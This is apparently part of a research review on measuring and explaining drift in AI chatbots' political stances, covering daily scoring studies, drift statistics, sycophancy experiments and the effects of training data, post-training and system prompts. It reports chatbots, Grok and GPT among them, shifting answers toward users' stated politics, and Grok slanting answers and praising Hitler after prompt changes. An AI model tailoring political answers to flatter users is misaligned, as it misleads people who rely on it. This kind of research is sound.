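Reordering the items probably accounts for another part of the change. Both runs on the same day used the same order, but the order changed each day. For every chatbot, scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. One more day of news is unlikely to change a chatbot's judgment of a law from 2010, so Vasilyev attributes most of this jump to the new order, though the design can't fully separate the two effects. Over the next 24 days, the gap grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral.

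The chatbots mostly agreed with one another. Two configurations gave the same action opposite signs in only 4.3% of same-day comparisons, and all five ranked the administrations in the same order. The average scores were +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second.

The scores could still be wrong despite this agreement. There are no established correct answers for a policy's effects over 50 years, and models that learned from similar texts may share the same errors. Three of the five configurations came from Anthropic, and Opus 5 had helped to choose the items. The prompt also named the administration behind each action. Vasilyev didn't test whether this affected the scores, but it might have, since party labels changed some of GPT-4o mini's votes on parliamentary motions.

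### Three changes behind the names

Vasilyev asked the Claude models each day how recent their knowledge was. Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it answered the end of August. On those days its comments were 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less beneficial (3.41 instead of 3.67) and less disputed among experts (3.49 instead of 3.78). It also scored presidential actions zero about twice as often, but the average size of its scores for those actions barely changed.

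To test whether this was chance, Vasilyev considered all 475,020 ways of choosing six days from the 29 on which Sonnet gave a single date. Fewer than 48 of them produced as large a difference in the ratings of expert disagreement. This test treats the days as interchangeable, so anything else that lasted about a week could also have produced a low count. The best evidence against such a coincidence is that on 22 September Sonnet gave January again, and its comments and ratings returned to normal until the next day.

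A model's statement about its own knowledge does not reliably identify it, but the match suggests that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name. What it was is unknown, though it was not Sonnet 5.5, which gave June 2026 when it appeared on 28 September. Anthropic's promise not to change a model covers IDs in API requests, so a switch in the chat product would not break that promise.

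On 27 September the "incognito" option in Mistral's chatbot became "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate Think option disappeared. Vasilyev's account had moved to a new version of the product. Mistral had mentioned the move in its release notes, but the new version doesn't show which model it uses.

The answers changed in a single step and stayed changed. The average absolute action score fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Comments on the actions became almost three times as long. The gap between the scores and the average of the other four configurations shrank from 0.85 to 0.51. This step explains most of Mistral's large 25-day difference. Because Mistral moved accounts in phases, two users could have received different judgments from the same product on the same day.

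Claude Opus 5 became noticeably more neutral on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, at both effort settings. Its scores moved towards zero for all four administrations. At the Max setting, their average distance from zero was 1.97, compared with 2.89 on the other days before 22 September, and 14% were exactly zero, up from 2.5%. Words of doubt such as "uncertain" appeared in twice as many comments. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev continued to use Opus 5.

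Vasilyev had picked out the five unusual days after seeing the data, and testing days chosen that way makes almost any difference look significant. The statistical test therefore compared all nine days before the release with all days from the release onwards. Four of the nine earlier days were ordinary, but 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

The cause is unknown. Opus gave the same knowledge cutoff date throughout, and Anthropic's published system prompt for it had not changed since July. The two effort settings moved together, so the cause was probably something they shared. Sonnet's unusual days overlapped with Opus's, and Sonnet returned to normal for one day, the day Opus 5.5 was released. Preparations for that release could have affected both models, but this is only a guess.

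Someone who tested Opus 5 only on 19 September would have reported a more neutral model than users had for most of the month. A weekly test like the one in the 36-week study would have sampled that week once, possibly on one of its two ordinary days.

### Telling a change from noise

Kaplan's calibrated instrument, published in October 2026, can help determine whether a difference in a model's answers between two dates is real. It asks the model the same questions on both dates, in several wordings, and compares the answers question by question. The uncertainty depends on how much the differences vary across questions.

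Suppose that a researcher puts 100 political questions to a chatbot, several times each, in September and again in October. For each question, the researcher calculates the change in the share of left-leaning answers. The average change is −6 percentage points, and the changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average is then

$$SE = \frac{20}{\sqrt{100}} = 2 \text{ points}$$

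and the 95% confidence interval is −6 ± 1.96 × 2, or from −9.9 to −2.1. It excludes zero, so the change is larger than noise would normally produce. Kaplan estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole questions instead of using this formula, because different wordings of one question don't count as independent evidence.

Now suppose that the average change is only −1 point. The interval runs from −4.9 to +2.9 and includes zero, but this does not show that nothing changed. Kaplan's minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that the test would find 80% of the time:

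$$2.8 \times SE = 2.8 \times 2 = 5.6 \text{ points}$$

A real shift of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. The researcher can also report a 90% interval to show how large a change the test could have missed. Here the interval runs from −4.3 to +2.3 points, so any change is probably smaller than 4.3 points in either direction. Halving the minimum detectable drift to 2.8 points would take four times as many questions.

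To check whether these calculations are reliable, Kaplan ran a null test on two samples from one model. In the main set of questions, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 model versions, the expected 5%. Vasilyev's two runs a day are an incomplete null test of this kind because they left out the effect of reordering the items. Shuffling the items between the two runs would have given a fairer estimate of the noise between days.

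Kaplan tested the instrument on safety-related behaviour in two small open-weight models after deliberately changing them by fine-tuning, but did not test it on political questions or commercial updates. One model was fine-tuned on examples of which 75% contained harmful medical advice. When it reasoned before answering, it gave acceptable answers to questions about its own self-interest only 1.2 points less often than a version trained on sound advice. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. A drift test should therefore use the same reasoning setting as the people who rely on the chatbot, which is difficult if the company removes that setting, as Mistral did with its Think option.

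## Can an average score hide a change in stance?

An average can stay almost the same while the answers behind it change, because opposite changes cancel out and refusals dilute the rest.

Suppose a researcher asks two chatbots whether the government should limit rents, posing as a left-wing user half the time and a right-wing user the other half. The researcher scores each answer from 0 (no limits) to 10 (strict limits) and counts each refusal as 5.

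| Chatbot | Left-wing users | Right-wing users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses (5) | Refuses (5) | 5 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 5 |

If a company replaced A with B, the average score would not change, even though the model would now repeat each user's own view back to them.

With *K* equally large groups of users, the average is

$$\bar{s} = 5 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{u} a_u\,(s_u - 5)$$

where *a* is the share of answers to group *u* that take a position and *s* is the average score of those answers. Only the product of the two terms counts. Giving a group a 10 in 10% of answers has the same effect as giving it a 6 in 50% of them.

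Refusals aren't always neutral. Two judge models had left 555 abortion answers from an earlier GPT model unscored, nearly all of them as refusals. Timoneda scored these answers by hand in a pilot study, giving about 63% a 5 and 37% a 6, which is slightly on the side of legal abortion. There is still a case for counting a refusal as 5, since someone who reads a survey of both sides may come away with a middle position.

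### An experiment that counts refusals

In Timoneda's main experiment, which consisted of 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, refusals count as a result in their own right. In each conversation, the simulated user sent seven messages that revealed a randomly assigned view. A strongly conservative user, for example, wrote that life starts at conception and that abortion should be completely illegal. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer.

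The six systems were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for every combination of system, topic and user identity, including an anonymous user. The contested topics were abortion and Catalan independence, the settled topics were climate change and Nazism, and the control was pineapple on pizza.

Two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each answer took a position and scored those that did. "I think both sides have real merit" counted as a position, because the system presents it as its own view. The judges agreed on 94% of these decisions, and Timoneda left the disputed answers out of the stance scores. Both judges were also among the systems tested, but the main results held when either judge was used alone.

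### Abortion

The abortion scale runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The last two columns show how much a system's score rose with each of the four steps from a strongly conservative to a strongly liberal user.

| System | Refusals, all users | Took a position with strongly conservative users | Took a position with strongly liberal users | Rise per step, refusals left out | Rise per step, refusals scored 5 |
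|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | 76% | 90% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 16% | 26% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Mistral | 78% | 9% | 31% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Grok | 85% | 14% | 24% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Claude | 92% | 35% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Gemma | 100% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

GPT's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users, which matched their own view, and 4.8 for strongly conservative users, which was a compromise. Grok's answers ranged from about 4 for strong liberals to almost 0 for strong conservatives.

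Claude took a position with strongly conservative users seven times as often as with strongly liberal ones. The average score hides this difference because refusals are scored as 5, so it rises by only 0.02 per step. Some of the positions Claude took were for legal abortion and some were against. With refusals excluded, the rise is 0.30, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only 65 answers and could reflect which conversations Claude took a position in. The difference in how often it took a position with each group is much better supported.

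A refusal can also come too late to keep a system neutral. DeepSeek refused about three-quarters of the direct questions, but only after replying to the user's own statements. Its replies to the final statement averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. Timoneda had not planned this analysis in advance and calls it exploratory.

The models' behaviour on abortion didn't predict their behaviour on Catalan independence. On independence, Claude refused nearly every user, while DeepSeek took a position in about two-thirds of its answers. DeepSeek's scores ranged from 1.7 for users who firmly supported Spanish unity to 9.8 for those who firmly supported independence.

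At the end of the abortion conversations, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns. Only Grok's answers varied with the user's views on abortion. Grok replied with just "Yes" in 16 of its 46 answers to strong opponents of abortion, and never did so to a supporter of abortion rights. One judge gave a bare "Yes" and a bare "No" the same score of 5, and the pattern is not statistically significant on that judge's scores alone.

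### Pizza, climate change and Nazism

On the question of pineapple on pizza, all six systems moved towards the user's opinion. Even Claude, which hardly ever took sides on abortion, averaged 4.5 with users who disliked pineapple and 8.2 with those who loved it. Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a policy, not an inability to adapt. The pizza control shows that the systems can adapt to a user, but not that anyone intended a particular pattern, such as Claude's greater readiness to answer conservatives.

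On climate change, a score of 10 represents the scientific consensus that warming is mainly human-caused and a serious threat. For GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral, answers to strong sceptics and strong believers scored within 0.2 points of each other. Grok's answers scored 9.6 for anonymous users but 6.8 for strong sceptics, and it sided outright with sceptics in between a fifth and a third of its answers to them.

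Gemma mostly kept to the scientific consensus when it answered, but it took a position only about half the time when the user was a sceptic. Scoring refusals as 5, which hid differences on abortion, here exaggerates Gemma's movement towards the user, raising it from 0.20 to 0.69 points per step. A 5 on this scale treats the science and the doubts about it as equally credible, so each refusal counts as a concession to the sceptic.

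All six systems condemned Nazism, whether or not the user had expressed sympathy for it, although the raw scores suggested otherwise. When pressed for a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, most systems replied "Yes", and the judges saw that word without the question. Often one judge gave it 5 and the other 0. Timoneda rescored the one-word replies in context, which raised Gemma's average for the last answer from 5.3 to 10.

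### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda ran the abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026, so those answers can be compared with Grok 4.3's answers from July. Each user group received 150 answers from each release.

| User | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: average score | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
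| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | – | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

Grok 3 took a position in 34, 44, 0, 20 and 2 answers to the five groups, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. With refusals scored as 5, its average over all 750 answers is

$$5 + \frac{34(4.24) + 44(0.05) + 20(-3.10) + 2(-5)}{750} = 5.10$$

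The same calculation gives 4.72 for Grok 4.3. The average fell by only 0.38 on a ten-point scale, even though the answers given to strongly liberal users went from near-total support for legal abortion to a slightly restrictive position. With refusals excluded, the average fell from 5.74 to 3.58.

Changes can cancel out even within one group of users. Grok 4.3 gave moderately conservative users milder answers than Grok 3 did, but took a position two and a half times as often. Answers to this group therefore lowered the overall average by almost the same amount in both releases, 0.08 points for Grok 3 and 0.09 for Grok 4.3.

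Timoneda concludes that Grok stopped accommodating liberals but still accommodates conservatives. The evidence for the change is good for strong liberals, who received 34 and 44 answers from the two releases, with averages almost five points apart. Moderate liberals received the same average answer from both releases, though less often. The claim about conservatives is harder to judge. Grok 4.3 clearly accommodates strong conservatives when it answers, but Grok 3 took a position with them only twice, which is too few answers to show whether it did so to the same degree.

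The comparison is also limited because the February conversations were not part of the preregistered study and a single judge, GPT-5.5, scored both releases. The February conversations included no anonymous users, so the data can't show how Grok's default answer changed. They also don't show why its behaviour changed, or which release changed it, since xAI issued several versions in between.

Grok 3 is no longer available to question, so nobody outside xAI can fill these gaps. The July results may also be out of date. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test of Grok 4.7 that was public by late October.

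### Whom the model assumes it is answering

A model can make assumptions even about an anonymous user. Törnberg and Schimmel asked their six models to describe the person behind a standard test question, and 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 highly partisan questions, the models said 75% of the time that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer. Such statements are weak evidence, but they raise the possibility that a new release scores differently because it guesses differently about who is asking.

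Users can also reveal their politics either by describing themselves or by stating an opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 450 policy dilemmas, including a description of the user's political type, the user's opinion, both or neither. Models that moved a lot in response to opinions did not necessarily move much in response to descriptions. When the user gave both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. Testing one release with stated opinions and the next with party labels would therefore confuse two kinds of sensitivity.

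Chatbots can move towards a user's views even when the user never states their politics. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played users who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok without naming their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, most strongly with users at the extremes.

### Memory in real accounts

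These experiments all used invented users, but the Algorithms+Elections Project tested the accounts of 160 real ChatGPT users with memory on and off. They lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

Memory shifted answers towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or somewhat less than 0.1 points. A simple average could miss this shift entirely, because in a sample with as many Democrats as Republicans, equal shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. The project found the effect because it measured each answer's movement relative to the participant's own party.

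The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. In one example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy received a neutral answer with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3, the end of the scale. Most differences between answers with and without memory were far smaller and seem to have come from what the answers emphasised. Answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

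This effect is much smaller than the 3.6-point gap between GPT's abortion answers to strong liberals and strong conservatives. Timoneda's users had just spent several messages arguing about the topic of the question, while a real account may contain little about politics. The audit covers only one product over four days, and it may understate personalisation because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

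### What to record besides the mean

Timoneda proposes that developers report four quantities for each topic: the share of users who get an answer, how that share varies with the user's politics, how the stance varies with the user's politics, and what a refusal conveys. The published counts for Grok are enough to calculate the first three. As before, a "step" means one step from conservative to liberal.

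| Quantity | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, refusals scored 5 | 5.10 | 4.72 |
| Share of answers that take a position | 13% | 20% |
| Change in that share per step | +5.9 points | +0.8 points |
| Change in stance per step, refusals left out | +2.35 | +0.69 |

These figures reveal much more than the average does, but the last two are averages across user groups, so they show that Grok 4.3 follows its users less closely overall but not that the largest drop was among strong liberals. A release comparison therefore needs the share of positions, the average stance and the number of answers for each user group, including anonymous users. It also needs at least one settled topic, where a refusal scored as 5 would mean something different.

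Researchers also need to track refusals separately over time. Metaxa and Engler describe weekly monitoring in which GPT-5 refused more abortion questions in September 2025 and returned to its usual rate a week later. The result is preliminary, but researchers who compared two releases using data from that week could mistake a brief rise in refusals for a lasting difference.

The complete conversations are worth keeping too, because a researcher can use them to correct a rule that scores a one-word "Yes" incorrectly, or to have a new judge score both releases even after the company has withdrawn the older one.

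## Why do stances differ and shift?

Every stage of building a chatbot can change its political answers, from the choice of training text to the instructions the operator adds at the end (the system prompt). Experiments show this directly for post-training and system prompts. The evidence on training text is mostly correlational, because few developers publish the text they use.

### The training text

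Meta says it trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, including public posts from Facebook and Instagram. It doesn't name its largest public datasets, and Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives it a 0 on that question.

Researchers can examine training text only when a developer releases it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training text of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

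| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
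| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political documents made up about 2% to 6% of each dataset, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifiers missed more left-leaning than right-leaning news articles when checked against human labels.

Ceron and colleagues also found an average correlation of 0.88 between the stance of each dataset and the stance of the model trained on it, across eight policy issues such as migration and the welfare state. They caution that this doesn't show that the data caused the models' stances. The four pre-training datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would match text it had never been trained on almost as well. For example, if two datasets correlate at 0.96 and a model correlates at 0.92 with one of them, its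 correlation with the other must be at least 0.77. The result fits the idea that web text pushes different companies' models in the same direction, but it can't explain why two companies' models differ.

### From base model to assistant

Early evidence on post-training came from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They put 1,498 Pew survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Their measure of agreement is

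$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W_q}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

Here *Q* is the set of questions, *N* is the number of answer options, and *W* is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the options to match the group's. If everyone in a group chooses "a great deal" and the model always chooses the next of four options, *W* is 1 and the agreement is 0.67.

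The answers of OpenAI's base model davinci agreed about equally with those of very conservative Americans (a score of 0.772) and very liberal ones (0.768). For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, the scores were 0.661 and 0.711. Agreement fell with both groups, but about twice as much with the very conservative one. Agreement probably fell with both because the tuned model put nearly all its probability on one answer, while the members of any real group disagree. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Models tuned on human feedback also moved closer to the views of educated and wealthy people.

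Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three open-weight families: Llama, Mistral and Falcon. They tested 11 models in total, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. They presented each statement in its original form, reworded and politically reversed, each with ten different introductions. They ran the full set three times, which produced 88,110 answers.

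The score is half the difference between a model's net agreement with right-wing statements and its net agreement with left-wing ones:

$$B = \frac{(P_{\text{agree}} - P_{\text{disagree}})_{\text{right}} - (P_{\text{agree}} - P_{\text{disagree}})_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the base models scored close to zero, and the instruction-tuned versions in all three families scored further left.

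However, a base model also scores zero if it agrees with both a statement and its reverse. The base models' scores also depended heavily on the wording of the introduction. The 7-billion-parameter Llama looked moderately left-wing when Faulborn and colleagues asked for its opinion, but strongly right-wing when they asked it to "please respond".

Ceron and colleagues' results suggest that this noise can hide a weak leaning. They collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements and found that the base version of OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, though its stance was too weak to be statistically significant on two of the eight issues. In OLMo 3, at least, post-training seems to have strengthened an existing leaning rather than created one.

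### Which training step sets the stance?

The two main steps of post-training are instruction tuning on example answers and preference training on ranked answers. To separate their effects, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They saved copies of each model during training and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

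The instruction tuning used either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers. Neither dataset has a political purpose. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. Training it on Alpaca raised that share by only 1 point but raised the share of answers supporting immigration by 15. The models had picked up the stances common in their training examples, since 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

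A company could therefore change its next model's political answers just by replacing its general-purpose examples. Similarly, when other researchers fine-tuned downloaded models on neutral texts, the models' compass scores moved.

Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on two standard datasets changed stances very little, though this does not hold for every topic. On abortion, support rose by 5 to 11 points, depending on the training method, but support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with one method and 27 with another.

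Standard preference data does little to shift a model's views, because the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style rather than stance. The researchers therefore built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With these pairs, the effect depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the pairs themselves, increased support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were preferred, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when the opposing answers were preferred.

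A second method, proximal policy optimisation, left stances almost unchanged. It first trains a reward model *r*, then adjusts the assistant *π* to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where *x* is a prompt and *y* is the assistant's answer. The second term is a penalty that grows as the assistant's answers move away from those of *π*_ref, the model as it was after instruction tuning. With a smaller *β*, stances moved more.

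These were small models, and large developers may divide training between stages differently. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes how Meta used "lightweight" instruction tuning followed by a long stage of reinforcement learning. Meta removed more than half of its example answers because having too many restricted what the model could learn later. Instruction tuning may matter less in a model built this way.

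### Grok's changing instructions

The clearest documented case of a company changing a chatbot's politics is Grok in 2025, and much of the change came through its system prompt. On 14 May, someone at xAI added an instruction that led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" and restored the old prompt. xAI has since published Grok's system prompts.

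In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing political violence tended to be deadlier. In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims (Fortune, 2025). The second instruction required such claims to be "well substantiated with empirical evidence", according to The Decoder. Within days, Grok had praised Hitler. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. It introduced a new prompt on 11 July and restored an earlier one on 15 July.

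The New York Times later measured the effect, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, under each of the historical system prompts. If the underlying model stayed the same, any difference came from the prompt or from ordinary variation between answers.

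Under the prompt of 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions were further right than before, mainly on government and the economy. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt but named the left under the prompt of 6 July. On social issues, however, The Decoder says that Grok still leaned left, while heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* says that its answers moved further left.

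A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, was much more neutral on the same questions, so the prompt seems to explain much of the public chatbot's slant in mid-2025. It's less likely to explain why Grok 4.3 took a right-leaning position on transgender rights in a 2026 test through the API. Musk had also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. PolitiFact found many false claims among the replies, including one that second-hand smoke isn't real.

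Some of Grok's behaviour was apparently unintended. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, when asked what it thought, searched for what Musk or the company had said on the topic. In response, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

Search can also affect a chatbot's stance in other ways. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study of nearly 500 American election contests in which Grok recommended the Republican 92% of the time, partly based on conservative sources. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers also found hidden instructions added to some requests, so a published prompt may not be the whole prompt. An audit that looks only at answers could help when the full prompt is unknown. *Don't Change My View* (2025)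 tested such an audit on Grok 4's published prompt and a version rewritten from a conservative Christian viewpoint. The results were promising but covered only one pair of prompts.

### Meta's aim for Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left because of the text available on the internet. It said it wanted Llama to explain both sides of a contentious issue without favouring either.

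Meta reported that refusals on debated topics had fallen from 7% for Llama 3.3 to below 2% for Llama 4. It also said that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok. The announcement doesn't include the questions or the actual rate of strongly leaning answers, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) cites experts who saw the effort more as an appeal to the political right than as a search for neutrality.

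Independent tests did not find Llama 4 especially balanced. It scored lowest of the models Anthropic compared in its 2025 test with paired requests, and it was further left than Llama 3 in Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's essay-based test. Meta's figures could still be correct, because refusing less often can by itself move a model's compass score away from the centre.

### Training a model to be even-handed

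Phan and colleagues' "Political Consistency Training" shows that a small amount of training can change a model's political behaviour. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B to use similar rhetoric for both sides and to give real help with each request, the two qualities that their benchmark measures with paired topics.

1. They prepared about 500 prompts to train balanced rhetoric and about 500 to train helpfulness.
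2. For each topic in the first set, a language model wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer to serve as reference points, or "anchors".
3. Qwen answered the prompts. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, placed each answer to the first set on a scale from 1 (like the left-leaning anchor) to 5 (like the right-leaning one). It also scored how helpful the answer was.
4. For the second set, the judge scored only helpfulness, from 0 for a refusal to 5 for a direct and thoughtful answer.
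5. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable.

The reward for an answer *y* is

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{help}}(h) & \text{for helpfulness prompts} \\ r_{\text{balance}}(b)\cdot r_{\text{aux}}(h') & \text{for balance prompts} \end{cases}$$

where *h* and *h′* are the helpfulness scores and *b* is the position between the anchors. The balance reward is highest at 3, the midpoint.

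Neither reward would work alone, because the model could satisfy the balance reward by always hedging or refusing, and the helpfulness reward by arguing whatever the user asks for.

Multiplying the two scores for balance prompts also stops evasive answers from scoring well on balance alone. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an evasive answer might get 1 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness. Adding the scores would give it 1.1 out of 2, while multiplying them gives it 0.1 out of 1.

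The table shows the results. To avoid relying on the training judge, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade their own benchmark.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Average of the two | 36.3% | 78.3% |
| Anthropic's paired requests | 82% | 98% |

The training rewarded much the same qualities that the researchers' own benchmark measures, so a large gain on that benchmark is unsurprising. The rise on Anthropic's requests, which are worded quite differently, is better evidence that the change carries over to other prompts. Using Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness as a system prompt was less effective, because they made Claude's rhetoric more consistent but reduced its helpfulness by about as much.

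It is unclear whether the training also changed Qwen's own policy preferences. According to the paper's text, they became more centrist, but according to a figure caption, they stayed in the same range. Any slant in the method's anchors would also carry over into its results, and the topics are mostly American.

A developer could use the same procedure to train a model towards a target other than balance, such as the right-leaning anchor, by giving the highest reward at 4 instead of 3. If about a thousand prompts can more than double a model's score on this benchmark, much smaller changes in post-training could plausibly produce the rises and falls between successive GPT releases.

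### Why do so many models lean left?

Researchers and companies disagree about why models commonly lean left. Meta attributes it to internet text, and Ceron and colleagues' counts offer limited support for this. The leaning may also come from the people who rate answers. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three open reward models trained on human preferences. All three scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones on the same topics.

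That can be true even though Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference training usually moves stances little. A reward model may score one political statement slightly higher than another, yet have little influence on an assistant whose candidate answers hardly differ in stance.

Company policy explains some differences between models, but it explains their shared left lean less well. xAI and Meta both set out to correct a left lean, but their models still leaned left in most later tests.

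Fulay and colleagues also examined the most disputed explanation, that training a model to be truthful pushes it to the left. They trained Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights as reward models that prefer true statements to false ones, using four collections of facts that included science questions and claims checked against Wikipedia. They removed the political content, which made up at most about 2% of any collection. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements.

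The reward models gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection. The gap usually grew with model size. All three sizes belong to the same family, so this comparison is better controlled than most comparisons of large and small chatbots. However, reward models score text rather than answer users.

The result doesn't establish that left-wing positions are truer. Fulay and colleagues point out that the reward models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth. They tested one version of this objection with a simple model that looks only at three-word sequences. It leaned similarly on one dataset, the facts written by language models, but not on the other three. GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, may also have made one side's statements sound more factual.

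The pattern across topics is another reason to doubt that the lean came from facts. If it did, it should be strongest where the two sides disagree about facts, as on climate change. But in the truth-trained models, the lean was about three and a half times as large on labour unions as on climate change. On taxation and the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning statements. Whether the state should execute murderers is mainly a question of values, so training on science questions gives no obvious reason to prefer either side.

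The use of Pythia also makes it hard to separate the effect of training for truthfulness from the effect of the pre-training text. Pythia was trained on The Pile, which had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents among the four pre-training datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined. Training for truthfulness may have strengthened an association the model already had between factual style and left-leaning views. Repeating the experiment with a base model trained on politically balanced text would test this.

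Training text is the best-supported explanation for the shared direction, since the imbalance appears in every dataset examined and OLMo 3 leaned the same way before any post-training. This explanation is still incomplete, because nobody has shown that changing the balance of the text would change the leaning by a similar amount.

### What outsiders can't tell apart

Different causes can produce identical answers. If a new release stops taking sides on abortion, the company may have trained it on more neutral examples, given its raters new guidelines or added a line to the system prompt. Outsiders often cannot make the comparisons needed to tell these explanations apart.

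| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Two models trained on different text but otherwise alike | The developer, or a well-funded open project |
| A post-training step | The same model before and after the step | Anyone for OLMo 3, only the company for GPT or Grok |
| System prompt | The same model with and without the prompt | Anyone with API access, if the company publishes the full prompt |
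| Web search | The same chatbot with search on and off | Anyone, if the product has that option |

Open weights only partly help explain why a model's stances shift. Anyone can compare the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1, but the difference between them combines every step of Meta's post-training, so the comparison alone doesn't show which step caused a shift.

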